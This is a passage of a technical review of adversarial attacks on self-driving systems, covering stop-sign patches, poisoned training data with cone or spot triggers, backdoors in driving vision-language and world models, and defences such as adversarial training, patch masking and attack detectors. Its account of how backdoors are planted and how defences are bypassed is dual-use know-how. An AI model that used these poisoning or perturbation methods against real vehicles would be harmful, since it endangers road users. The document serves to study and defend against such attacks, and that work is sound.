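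The researchers did not report how often a victim would follow a lead car with a blank screen. This comparison is important because a driving model may tend to follow the vehicle ahead anyway. A test on a small model car did include a comparison without a pattern, although it measured only steering. Without a pattern, the car steered almost straight, at an average of 1.4 degrees. A pattern for "left" changed the average to 20.5 degrees left, and one for "right" to 13.1 degrees right.

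### Attacks on end-to-end driving

An end-to-end model may have no separate tracker to filter out a bad frame. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) altered the finished camera image in the CARLA simulator. They used an image generator to produce a slightly different version of the whole frame, instead of adding noise to pixels. The attacker has access to the gradients of the network's image encoder but not to the weights of the part that plans the route.

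The researchers altered one frame in ten while SimLingo drove ten routes. Under attack, SimLingo completed an average of 17 per cent of each route, compared with 100 per cent without the attack, and had 1.5 collisions per route. Apollo's tracker would hardly react to a stop sign that disappeared from one frame in ten, because it waits for six missed detections in a row.

Route completion alone can be misleading. An older attack that shifts colours reduced it to zero, but only because the car never started moving. The projected gradient method reduced it to 23 per cent and caused more collisions than the new attack, but it changed the image far more visibly. The new attack's main advance was therefore in concealing the perturbation.

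This attack would be hard to carry out on a moving car. Computing one altered frame took about 6.7 seconds on a powerful graphics card. A simulator can be paused during the computation, but on the road, at 20 frames per second, the attacker would need a new altered frame every half second. The researchers propose using a few altered frames at critical moments, or printing the perturbation as a patch, but they have tested neither on a physical vehicle.

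The perturbations also transferred unevenly between models. Those computed on SimLingo caused a simulated safety violation in 13 per cent of cases on TransFuser, while those computed on TransFuser caused one in 47 per cent of cases on SimLingo. But every attack compared in that second direction, including the simple colour shift, caused violations in 45 to 51 per cent of cases, so SimLingo may be sensitive to almost any distortion.

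Zeng and colleagues call TransFuser modular, but it too is an end-to-end model that outputs a planned path. None of these studies ran the same attack on both an end-to-end model and a traditional chain of modules, so their success rates cannot be used to judge which design is safer. A traditional chain filters out short errors but acts fully on those that last. An end-to-end model can react at once to a brief or slight error, and usually corrects it just as quickly unless the attack continues. SimLingo also ignored the standing pedestrians, so not every false detection is dangerous when a model lacks a separate tracker.

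In their hardware tests, Nguyen and colleagues used a simpler design, in which a network picks a target point on the road and a controller steers towards it. They ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. Lane lines from a projector shifted the steering by 0.27 on the vehicle's own scale, about two thirds as much as projected gradient descent did. The projector attack needed no access to the software and no extra computation. Dropping frames cut the frame rate by three quarters but shifted the steering by less than 0.1.

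### Which attacks change driving

The table compares the attacks by how long the error lasts. The redesigned attack, the moving pedestrians and the rear screen are all effective because the error persists.

| Attack | Attacker's access | How the error lasts | Effect on driving | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published stop sign patterns | White-box | Fails at the distances where the car must decide | No violations | None with unaltered signs |
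| Redesigned stop sign patterns | White-box | Covers those distances | Violations in about 70% of runs | None with unaltered signs |
| Camouflage on a car | White-box | Grows over three frames | Hard braking in 55–62% of cases | 16–23% without the term that pushes the position |
| Two standing pedestrians | Surrogate | Ends as the car passes | No stops in 10 runs | No stops with ordinary shirts |
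| Two moving pedestrians | Surrogate | Lasts while they keep pace | 5 stops in 10 runs | 3 with a plain flower, 1 with ordinary shirts |
| Rear screen | Weights or a similar model | Lasts for the journey and adapts | 34 of 39 routes hijacked | Not reported |
| Altered camera frames | Encoder gradients | Recurs every ten frames | 17% of the route completed | 100% |

How long an error has to last depends on what the attacker wants. A hiding attack has to last until the car can no longer stop in time. An attack that makes the car brake only has to last until the planner acts, which can be much sooner. In the stereo camera tests, half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking.

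Motion helps by keeping the pattern in view or, with the camouflage, by changing the viewing angle, which produces a false movement. It is not essential, since a road patch and a redesigned stop sign both stay still.

Attacks on distance or path estimates have the further advantage that even a small error can immediately change the car's plan, whereas a small change in a classifier's scores has no effect until the label changes. Zhou and colleagues attacked the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead for this reason. These attacks also need more precise control over the network's output, which may be why the camouflage transferred poorly between detectors.

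### From simulators to full-size cars

Simulation supports some of these findings better than others. Braking distances and tracker delays follow from simple physics and known settings, so a hiding attack should also have to work at particular distances against real cars. The success rates are less certain because they depend on the images, the driving model and the attacker's timing, all of which may differ on a road. Wang and colleagues reduced the uncertainty about images by measuring detection rates on real video, and they cite earlier work in which results from the SVL simulator correlated closely with physical tests.

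The driving models in CARLA are a weaker substitute for commercial systems. *Dynamic Deception* examined 27 of them and found that only SimLingo both stopped for stop signs and drove normally when there were none. Much of the evidence on end-to-end driving therefore comes from one model. Simulated images also differ from real ones. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors trained on real photographs did significantly worse in CARLA until they were retrained on simulated images.

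Small vehicles have real cameras and motors, but they drive slowly. Nguyen and colleagues tested theirs at 1 to 2 metres per second. With three quarters of the frames missing, such a vehicle moves at most about 27 centimetres between images. A car at 100 km/h would move 3.7 metres in the same time, so the small effect of missing frames in these tests is weak evidence about a car on a motorway.

Lyu and colleagues also covered a full-size Audi with printed camouflage and photographed it with six cameras arranged like those of a self-driving car. Three detectors not used in designing the camouflage missed the car in 51 per cent of the cases in which they had detected it in normal paint. With an earlier camouflage, they missed it in about 36 per cent. The test did not include a tracker, a planner or a moving victim, so it does not show whether the detectors would miss the car in enough consecutive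 frames to cause a collision.

The lane stickers and the projected pedestrian changed how a production Tesla drove. Both attacks made the car detect something that was not there, and neither had to keep a real object hidden until the car needed to brake.

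## Attacks that exploit thin training data

Most attacks that change a car's driving need a pattern computed for the purpose. An attacker can do without one if the car's network already handles some ordinary object or situation badly. An attacker with access to the training data can also create such a weakness. In both cases, the attacker looks for situations that have few similar examples in the training data.

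### Why most driving data contain little about danger

A road scene varies in many ways at once, including the weather, the light, the type of road and the objects on it. If ten such features can each take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, different scenes. A set of 345,000 images could show at most 3.5 per cent of them. Developers therefore rely on the network to generalise, for example to recognise a tractor in fog after training on tractors in sunshine and cars in fog.

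Liu and Feng call the resulting problem the curse of rarity. They argue that the problem is hard because dangerous events are very improbable and depend on a great many variables, not because of the shape of the distribution, which people often describe as a "long tail" of unusual events.

At each training step, the network's weights change according to a gradient estimated from a batch of examples. Liu and Feng compare the variance, or random error, of two such estimates. One uses every example, while the other counts only those that show rare, dangerous events. If these events make up a share P of the data, then

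variance with all examples ≥ 10ʳ × variance with rare events only, where r = −log₁₀ P

They measure rarity by r, on a logarithmic scale where 10ʳ is 1/P, so the exponential growth in variance they describe is less severe than it sounds. For an event that appears in one image out of 1,000, r is 3 and the variance is at least 1,000 times as large. Variance falls in proportion to the number of examples, so the ordinary estimate needs at least 1,000 times as many to be equally precise.

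The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average and only add noise. This assumption is most accurate when a system is learning to handle emergencies. A detector learns about edges, shapes and roads from ordinary images, so the theorem probably overstates how badly the detector will do on a rare object.

Developers can partly compensate for the shortage of rare examples by giving rare classes more weight in training. According to Liu and Feng, such methods work when common classes are up to about 1,000 times as frequent as rare ones, but in safety-critical driving data the ratio often exceeds a million. The shortage gets worse as cars become safer, because they get into fewer dangerous situations for developers to learn from.

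*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) measured how scarce some objects are in driving datasets. It combined 11 existing datasets, with 423,798 images in all, and people spent eight months searching every image for 90 classes of rare objects and scenes, such as donkeys, wheelbarrows and office chairs.

Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images intended for training and validation, and some appear in fewer than 50. Ten of the 11 datasets lack at least one class. Objects can also be tiny, with a median box of less than 28 by 28 pixels in the category that includes balls and shopping carts.

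These counts come from research datasets. A carmaker's fleet can record far more, but a bigger fleet does not automatically produce better coverage. Embacher and colleagues, three of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, consider large-scale collection from customers' cars infeasible without filters that select the useful scenes.

### How an attacker changes the arithmetic

A safety estimate weights each kind of failure by how often it will occur. If a car meets situation i with probability pᵢ per mile and fails in a share fᵢ of those encounters, then

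expected failures per mile = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …

An attacker who stages situation i on a road doesn't have to wait for it to occur, so its probability in normal driving, pᵢ, no longer matters. Only theDL system's probability of failing in that situation, fᵢ, still matters, and the attacker can choose the situation where it is highest.

Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles a year and is weak in two situations. Situation A is fairly common but seldom causes a failure, while situation B is rare but nearly always causes one.

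| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance encounters | One per million miles | One per 100 million miles |
| Share of encounters that end in failure | 1% | 90% |
| Accidental failures per year | 10 | 9 |
| Failures if someone stages it where 200 of the cars pass | 2 | 180 |

A safety engineer would rank A and B about equally. An attacker would choose B, and could cause as many failures in one place as would happen by chance in 20 years. Fixing A would more than halve accidental failures but would not stop this attacker.

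The example favors the attacker by assuming that they have discovered B, which even the developers may not know about, and that 200 cars pass before anyone removes the object or the operator reacts to the first failures. A real obstacle in the road also endangers human drivers, so the attack exploits a gap in training only if the cars fail much more often than people do.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar positions

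Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested whether an unaltered object could fool a network by its position alone. They took detailed 3D models of 30 kinds of object found in traffic, 20 of them vehicles, and rendered each one at random positions, distances and angles against a plain background. An ImageNet classifier labelled 83 per cent of ordinary views correctly. On the random views, it labelled the median object correctly only 3.09 per cent of the time.

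The error rate of 97 per cent does not apply to roads, because many of the random views, such as upside-down fire trucks, would rarely occur there. The classifier also did worse on distant objects and had to choose among 1,000 labels.

The small size of the turns needed to fool the classifier is more worrying. The researchers started from random views that the classifier got right and changed one angle at a time. The smallest turn that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. Errors after such small turns look more like the brittleness that pixel perturbations exploit than the result of a kind of photograph missing from the training data.

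Other networks misread many of the same views. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different dataset, misread 75.5 per cent of the views that the first classifier had misread with at least 90 per cent confidence. This figure covers the 13 objects whose classes appear in both datasets. AlexNet, an older classifier, misread 99.9 per cent of such views, but it also misread 99.67 per cent of random views, so its result is little evidence that the errors transfer between networks.

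Alcorn and colleagues then trained AlexNet on random views of the 30 objects. Its error rate on those objects fell to 6.7 per cent, but it still misread 89.2 per cent of the views of seven new objects from the same classes. It had apparently learned to recognise those particular 3D models from every side, but not how other objects of the same kind look when turned.

The researchers connect their results to a fatal accident, which they give as an example of an error with no attacker involved. A Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky and drove into it. The researchers rely on a press report and suggest only that the view might have been out of distribution, so the case does not establish that a lack of similar training images caused the crash. Koopman's example of an early system that had trouble detecting people in yellow clothing is clearer evidence that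 missing training images matter.

Some newer models recognise objects in unusual positions far better than older ones. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on pictures of 51 objects, upright and rotated. Each picture came with a choice of two labels, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| | Upright | Rotated |
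|---|---|---|
| People with unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five large vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones another network had already got wrong, which made the test harder for networks than for people. Even on the rest, the best of the five vision networks scored only 82 per cent. Ollikka and colleagues do not know why Gemini did so well. It may have trained on different data or benefited from being able to compare the picture with the two labels. The test shows that the weakness is no longer universal, but not how a current driving system would handle an overturned truck, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and the pictures had no backgrounds.

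### Logos, blank signs and unknown objects

A classifier trained only on traffic signs must label every image as some traffic sign. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) tried to exploit this with a network that distinguished 43 types of German sign. The network labelled ordinary company logos as traffic signs, but with low confidence, and the label changed with the angle and the light. Blank coloured signs received confident labels, but these were just as unstable. A car's software can discard such detections by requiring a label to be both confident and stable.

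The researchers therefore altered the logos, using the same kind of averaging over simulated views that produced the stop sign stickers. They also filled shapes and lettering on blank signs with computed colours. Both methods produced adversarial examples from images outside the training distribution, so the study gives little evidence that an attacker could rely on an unaltered logo.

For a road test, the researchers printed two altered logos and two custom signs as posters and drove towards them at about 16 km/h. The classifier gave their chosen label in 52.5 per cent of frames with the logos and 96.5 per cent with the custom signs. These percentages exclude frames in which the system detected no sign.

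When Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a network trained to resist altered traffic signs, they succeeded with 11.4 per cent of digitally altered logos but only 2.5 per cent of altered signs. The defence had thin coverage because its training examples were all traffic signs.

Not every network reliably gives low confidence to unfamiliar objects. *OOVDet* (2026) reports that, in tests on general photographs, a typical detector often gave unknown kinds of object a familiar label with high confidence. A wrong label may still be harmless. According to *Semantic-Drive* (2025), detectors often mistake wheelchairs for pedestrians or cyclists, and a car should brake for any of them. Ignoring the object would be worse, and *Semantic-Drive* reports that traditional systems often filter out stationary objects that do not belong on a road, such as a dumpster, to reduce false alarms.

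### Driving models that barely react to a hazard

Current driving models have trained on many images of pedestrians, but few in which a pedestrian is standing in the car's path a second or two ahead. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tests such situations by inserting a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, at a point the self-driving car would reach in 0.5 to 2 seconds. The original and edited scenes differ only in the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any difference in a model's plans comes from the object. The objects were not designed to deceive a network, and an ordinary detector found them in 99.3 per cent of the front-camera images.

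The cars were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, an object two seconds away is about 22 metres ahead, and hard braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in less than 8 metres. The table shows by how many percentage points the share of safe plans rose when an object two seconds ahead was visible to the model. The researchers tested each model on scenes from a dataset it had trained on. DriveWAM and SimWAM are world-action models, which build on video-generating networks. The other four are vision-language-action models.

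| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

In the best of these results, for Alpamayo 1.5 and a standing pedestrian, 62 per cent of the plans were still unsafe. The two Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan. When a pedestrian was in the way, they usually wrote that the car should slow down or stop, but then planned too little braking. The models had mostly detected the danger, so their training seems to have lacked examples of how to respond to it.

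More training on ordinary driving made the failure worse. Over three training stages, ReCogDrive's score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but in scenes below 20 km/h, the benefit of seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead fell from 10.4 percentage points to 4.9 and then 3.3. A short round of extra training on edited scenes raised the benefit, averaged over all objects and times, from 0.5 points to 41.4. Both results support the view that thin data cause this failure.

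Theodoridis and colleagues examined only one four-second plan for each scene, so they cannot tell whether a model would have braked harder a moment later. A commercial car may also have a separate emergency brake. Hazards at least two seconds away would be the most useful to an attacker, since a person or object that appears half a second ahead is dangerous to human drivers too.

### How a backdoor gets into a network

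An attacker who can write to the training set does not have to search for a gap. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated this with a detector for American traffic signs. The attacker first chooses a trigger, which can be a harmless-looking mark such as a yellow square the size of a sticky note. They copy some training images of stop signs, add the trigger to each copy and label the copies as speed limit signs. Training then proceeds in the usual way, by minimising the total loss

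Σ L(f(x), y) over clean images + Σ L(f(x′), y′) over poisoned images

Here f is the network, x is a clean image with its correct label y, and x′ is an image with the trigger and the false label y′. If no clean image contains the trigger, the two sums hardly conflict. The network can reduce both by learning to recognise stop signs and to classify those with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Once the car is on the road, the attacker only has to put the trigger on a real stop sign.

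Gu and colleagues tried three triggers, and each made the network read more than 90 per cent of stop signs as speed limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for a network without a backdoor. A developer who tested only average accuracy on clean images would probably miss the backdoor. Checking each class separately might have raised suspicion, because with one trigger, accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent.

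After retraining, the backdoor trigger still caused errors, but no longer reliably. When the researchers retrained the final layers of a backdoored network on clean images of Swedish signs, it correctly labelled 74.9 per cent of ordinary signs but only 61.6 per cent of those with the trigger.

This attacker controlled the whole training process, which gives much more power than slipping a few images into a dataset. A company hired to train the network might have that control, as might someone who publishes a trained network for others to adapt.

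### Backdoors in lane detection and driving models

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, assumed an attacker with less access, who supplies or labels some of the images but does not control the training or know which algorithm the developer will use. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones in an arrangement that the researchers could not find in common driving datasets. In the poisoned images, they redrew the lane to lead into the neighbouring one.

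The researchers poisoned 20 of 3,626 training images, or 0.55 per cent. When the cones that triggered the backdoor were in view, four lane detectors trained on the poisoned data pointed the car 16 to 25 degrees away from the correct direction, compared with 1 to 3 degrees for detectors trained on clean images. Without the cones, the backdoor made almost no difference. Poisoning 100 images instead of 20 added at most 5 degrees to the error.

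Anyone who checked the poisoned images could notice a lane in the wrong place. A second version of the attack hides the change by exploiting the way training software shrinks images before using them. The full-size image shows an ordinary road with a correct label. When the software shrinks it, the altered pixels form a picture of a different road with the cones on it, so the label no longer matches the image. The attacker has to know or guess the shrinking method, but only a few are in common use.

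Han and colleagues also tested the backdoor on vehicles. It caused a small unmanned vehicle to mistake a right turn for a left turn, drive off course and hit trees at the roadside. The researchers had poisoned the vehicle's network themselves.

A trigger made of cones in a particular arrangement looks different as the car approaches. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used shapeless spots instead, so that mud on the road or the lens can activate the backdoor despite changes in viewpoint, weather and light. Such a trigger may also go off by accident, and the resulting errors could lead the developer to investigate.

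*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the idea to models that drive, by poisoning the stage of training in which a vision-language model learns to follow instructions. The backdoor activates only when a visual trigger and a text pattern occur together. This makes accidental activation unlikely, but the attacker has to influence both the text that the model receives and the scene in front of the car.

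*BadDreamer* (2026) targets video world models, which predict the next frames of a drive. The attacker adds an approaching rider to the first four frames of a training clip and leaves the next four unaltered. The model learns to predict that this rider will disappear, and a planner that relied on its prediction might treat the road as clear. Checking only the last four frames would not reveal the attack.

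*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports taking control of a vision-language-action model's actions after poisoning 1 per cent of its training data. Its experiments concern robots that handle objects, so they do not show that poisoning 1 per cent would be enough to control a driving model.

### Whether a rare trigger needs fewer poisoned images

There is a good theoretical reason to expect that it does. Suppose k clean images contain the trigger with the correct label, and m poisoned images contain it with the false one. A network that could not otherwise tell these images apart would do best to give the false label a probability of

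m / (m + k)

The network predicts the false label only if the trigger appears in more poisoned training images than clean ones. If the trigger is an object that already appears in 250 clean images, the attacker needs at least 251 poisoned ones. If it never appears in clean images, the attacker needs only enough poisoned images for the network to learn the pattern.

The experiments are consistent with this reasoning but do not test it. Han and colleagues chose a trigger that was absent from normal data. In an earlier experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues put their trigger in a corner that was dark in every clean image. Both teams wanted to prevent accidental activation, and neither reported comparing its trigger with a common one. Han and colleagues found that 20 poisoned images worked nearly as well as 100, which is what one would expect if no clean images contradicted the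 false labels.

It is also unclear whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the dataset. For a fleet dataset of 10 million images, the lane attack might still need only 20, or it might need 0.55 per cent, which is about 55,000. A dishonest supplier could hide 20 images much more easily than 55,000.

Neither study assumes direct access to a carmaker's fleet data. An outsider could place odd objects where the fleet's cars will record them, but would not control the labels. If the developer labelled the images correctly, they would help fill the gap in the training data. End-to-end models may be more exposed because many of them learn by imitating recorded human driving, with the driver's actions serving as the labels. A malicious driver in a car that collects training data could therefore supply both the scene and the wrong response. Comparing drivers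 with one another would make this harder.

### How these attacks compare with pixel perturbations

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What happens on the road | Control over the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation | Gradients or a surrogate model, and access to the car's image data | Software alters the camera image | High, if the perturbation fits the target network |
| Unusual object | Knowledge of a gap in the training data | The car passes an unaltered object | Low, because the network's existing weakness determines the error |
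| Altered logo or custom sign | Gradients or a surrogate model | The car passes a printed sign | Fairly high, if the pattern survives distance and light |
| Backdoor | Access to the training data or the training process | The car passes the trigger | High, but fixed before training |

An attacker with little technical skill and no access to the car can use an unusual object, but cannot choose what mistake the network makes. If the network misclassifies an overturned bus as some other large vehicle, the car may still stop for it.

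A basic backdoor does not require a gradient either, and the attacker can choose both the trigger and the error. But the attacker has to act before the developer trains the network, perhaps long before any car uses it, and cannot correct a badly chosen trigger afterwards. If the developer discards the poisoned images and retrains from scratch, the attacker has to start over. If nobody finds the images, every car that runs the network has the backdoor, and the attacker does not need a pattern computed on a surrogate model to transfer.

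## Whether defences and more data remove the weakness

Retraining on corrected data can remove a backdoor or fill a gap, but an attacker can compute new perturbations for the retrained network.

### Training on the attacks

The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, makes attacks part of the training. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done their worst to each image:

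min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over training images x with correct labels y. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current network with several steps of projected gradient descent (the inner maximum), then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images (the outer minimum). Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with seven attack steps takes about eight times as long as ordinary training.

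Adversarial training also makes the network less accurate on unaltered images. Suppose a pixel is on average 0.05 brighter than a midpoint in photographs of stop signs and 0.05 darker in photographs of other signs. The pixel is a useful clue, but an attacker who can change it by up to 0.1 can turn +0.05 into −0.05, which indicates the wrong class. Adversarial training therefore pushes the pixel's weight towards zero, and the network loses a clue that helps on unaltered images.

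To measure this loss of clean accuracy, Bunzel compared the 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. The table gives the most robust model for each test and the average loss across all robust models in that test.

| Test images and budget | Clean accuracy of the leader | Robust accuracy of the leader | Average clean accuracy lost |
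|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

The best model's robust accuracy is 30 percentage points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has images of the same size but 10 classes instead of 100. On ImageNet, an attacker can still cause an error on about a fifth of the images that the best model would otherwise label correctly. A carmaker that used these defences would get partial protection but more mistakes in ordinary traffic, where almost all driving takes place.

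Progress has slowed. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44 to 71 per cent over six years. They found that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. The best robust accuracy has since risen by about four percentage points, and the newest model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison dates from 2024.

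Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71 per cent with a better mix of model size, computing power and synthetic images, and predicts that performance will level off below 100 per cent. People also misjudged many of the altered images that the model got wrong. In those cases the perturbation had changed what the picture showed, which breaks the rule that the correct answer must stay the same. A score of 75 per cent therefore understates how close the best CIFAR-10 models are to human performance, at least for this kind of attack.

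### Attacks that the network did not train on

Adversarial training uses a particular norm and budget, and a real attacker can ignore both. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test defences, describes a benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. The models' average robustness across attacks had improved over time, but under the worst attack for each model they did worse than random guessing. A strong enough attack will defeat any model, so the worst-case result depends partly on the highest strengths that Dai and colleagues included. Still, a high rank on a leaderboard for one norm is little evidence of robustness under other norms.

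The same problem affects driving software. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained a YOLOv8 detector to find stop signs after various attacks. One version, trained on images altered by the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, handled images altered by the fast gradient sign method worse than the original detector did. It found 60.4 per cent of the signs, about the same as the original's 61.0 per cent, but only 67.0 per cent of its detections were correct, down from 89.7 per cent.

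Training on a mixture of four kinds of altered image worked better. The detector found 95.2 per cent of the signs altered by the fast gradient sign method. It found 89.0 per cent of the signs altered with stickers, up from 83.8 per cent before. Stickers are the closest of the four to what someone beside a road could do. An attacker could still use a kind of alteration that was not in the training mixture.

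### A guarantee against patches

Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on robustness. A certified defence gives a lower bound by proving that, for certain images, no attack within stated limits can change the answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) presents a certified defence against patches that works with any image classifier.

The method blanks out parts of the image. The defender chooses the largest patch size to defend against, then prepares a set of masks so that at least one completely covers a patch of that size, wherever it lies. In the first round, the classifier labels the image once with each mask in place. If all the labels agree, the method returns that label.

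If the masked images receive different labels, the method takes each image with a minority label and applies every mask in turn as a second mask. If all the doubly masked versions of one of these images receive its minority label, the method outputs that label. If no image passes this test, the method outputs the majority label.

The guarantee holds for any image that the classifier would label correctly, without a patch, under every possible pair of masks. Suppose the image shows a stop sign with a patch that makes the classifier answer "speed limit". At least one mask covers the patch, and with that mask in place the classifier answers "stop sign". The masked images therefore cannot all agree on "speed limit". Two cases remain:

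- If "speed limit" is the majority label, "stop sign" is a minority label. Adding any second mask to the image with the covered patch leaves an ordinary stop sign under two masks, which the classifier always labels correctly. "Stop sign" passes the second round and wins.
- If "stop sign" is the majority label, some masks may have left the patch visible and produced "speed limit". One of the second masks will cover the patch and bring back "stop sign", so "speed limit" fails the second round and the majority label stands.

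On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues labelled 83.9 per cent of clean images correctly. They also proved that 62.1 per cent of all the images would still be labelled correctly if an attacker added a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. The proof holds whatever the patch looks like and whatever the attacker knows.

The assumptions are harder to meet on a road. The basic guarantee covers one patch of limited size, but the stop sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues covered several separate areas, and a poster can cover the whole sign. Defending against two patches requires masks for every pair of positions, and a distant sign 25 pixels wide may be unrecognisable under two masks. The proof applies to a classifier that labels a whole image, so it does not directly cover a detector searching a street scene. It also gives no protection against an appearing attack in which the whole object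 is fake, because there is no real sign underneath.

Speed is another difficulty. With 36 masks, even an image that gets the same label under every mask needs 36 runs of the classifier, or 720 a second at 20 frames per second. It is also impossible to check while driving which images the guarantee covers, because the check requires the unpatched image and its correct label.

### Cleaning the image

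Removing the perturbation before the image reaches the network requires fewer resources. Chen and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on the OpenPilot network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. They used an improved version of projected gradient descent to alter the part of each video frame that showed this vehicle. The table gives the average error in the estimated distance. A positive error means that the network overestimated the distance.

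| Defence | Vehicle 0–20 m ahead | Vehicle 60–80 m ahead | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.5 m | +8.5 m | None |
| Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours | +25.6 m | +2.2 m | About 20 ms |
| Using fewer brightness levels | +28.9 m | +0.9 m | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | +5.0 m | −21.3 m | About 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | +5.8 m | +1.5 m | None |
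| Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model | +5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1–2 s |

Without a defence, the network could estimate that a car 15 metres ahead was almost 50 metres away, an error large enough to make adaptive cruise control accelerate. Random changes removed most of this error but made distant vehicles appear more than 20 metres closer than they were, which could cause needless braking. The diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noisy pictures into realistic ones, did well at both distances but was slow. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres in the time the model takes to clean one image.

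Chen and colleagues consider adversarial training on mixed attacks the best balance, because it adds no delay. They warn that it harms distance estimates at long range, citing an average error of −43 metres for vehicles 60 to 80 metres away in images with random noise. Under the three other attacks, the same network's average error at that distance was at most 1.5 metres, so the large error may be an anomaly rather than a general effect of the training.

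### Raising an alarm

A car could also try to detect tampering without altering the image. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents such a detector for end-to-end driving systems. Most earlier detectors check a system's intermediate outputs, such as boxes around objects, which an end-to-end system may not produce. This one uses only the images from three cameras with overlapping views, taken at two successive moments, and looks for inconsistencies between the camera views or implausible changes in the scene.

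The researchers trained the attack detector on one simulated route and tested it on another, with three attacks. One blurred the image, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another left coloured strips, as electromagnetic interference can, and the third added a perturbation that made object detectors report objects that were not there. The attack detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including the type of attack, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

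The detector with the perfect score had trained on the same three attacks it was tested on. Sahu and colleagues also tried two methods that learn only what normal images look like and flag anything unusual. Both recognised the blur perfectly but detected none of the ghost-object images and mistook almost every clean image for electromagnetic interference. The perfect score therefore shows that a detector can learn to recognise known attacks, but it is little evidence of how well one would recognise new ones.

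The test was also too small to show how often the detector would raise false alarms. It raised none in 1,780 clean samples, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17 per cent. At 20 frames per second, a rate of 0.17 per cent would produce about 120 false alarms an hour. Sahu and colleagues suggest that a car could respond to an alarm by coming to a safe halt, but an attacker could then stop the car just by setting off the alarm.

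### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers often test a defence with attacks designed for an undefended network. A real attacker may learn about the defence and design around it, so a fair test has to use adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account.

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015, and it seemed to reduce the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The method trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, both networks divide their raw scores by a large number, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. The second network is then used without this division.

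If the temperature is 100, a gap of 5 between two classes' scores in training becomes 500 in use. The less likely class gets a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which a computer normally rounds to zero. Tiny changes to the pixels then have no measurable effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it has no direction in which to change the image. But the boundary between the classes is still about as close to the image as before.

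Carlini and Wagner bypassed defensive distillation in 2016 by following the gradient of the network's raw scores, which distillation had not flattened. Their attack succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. Distillation had made the directions in which the network was weak harder to find, but had not made the network more robust.

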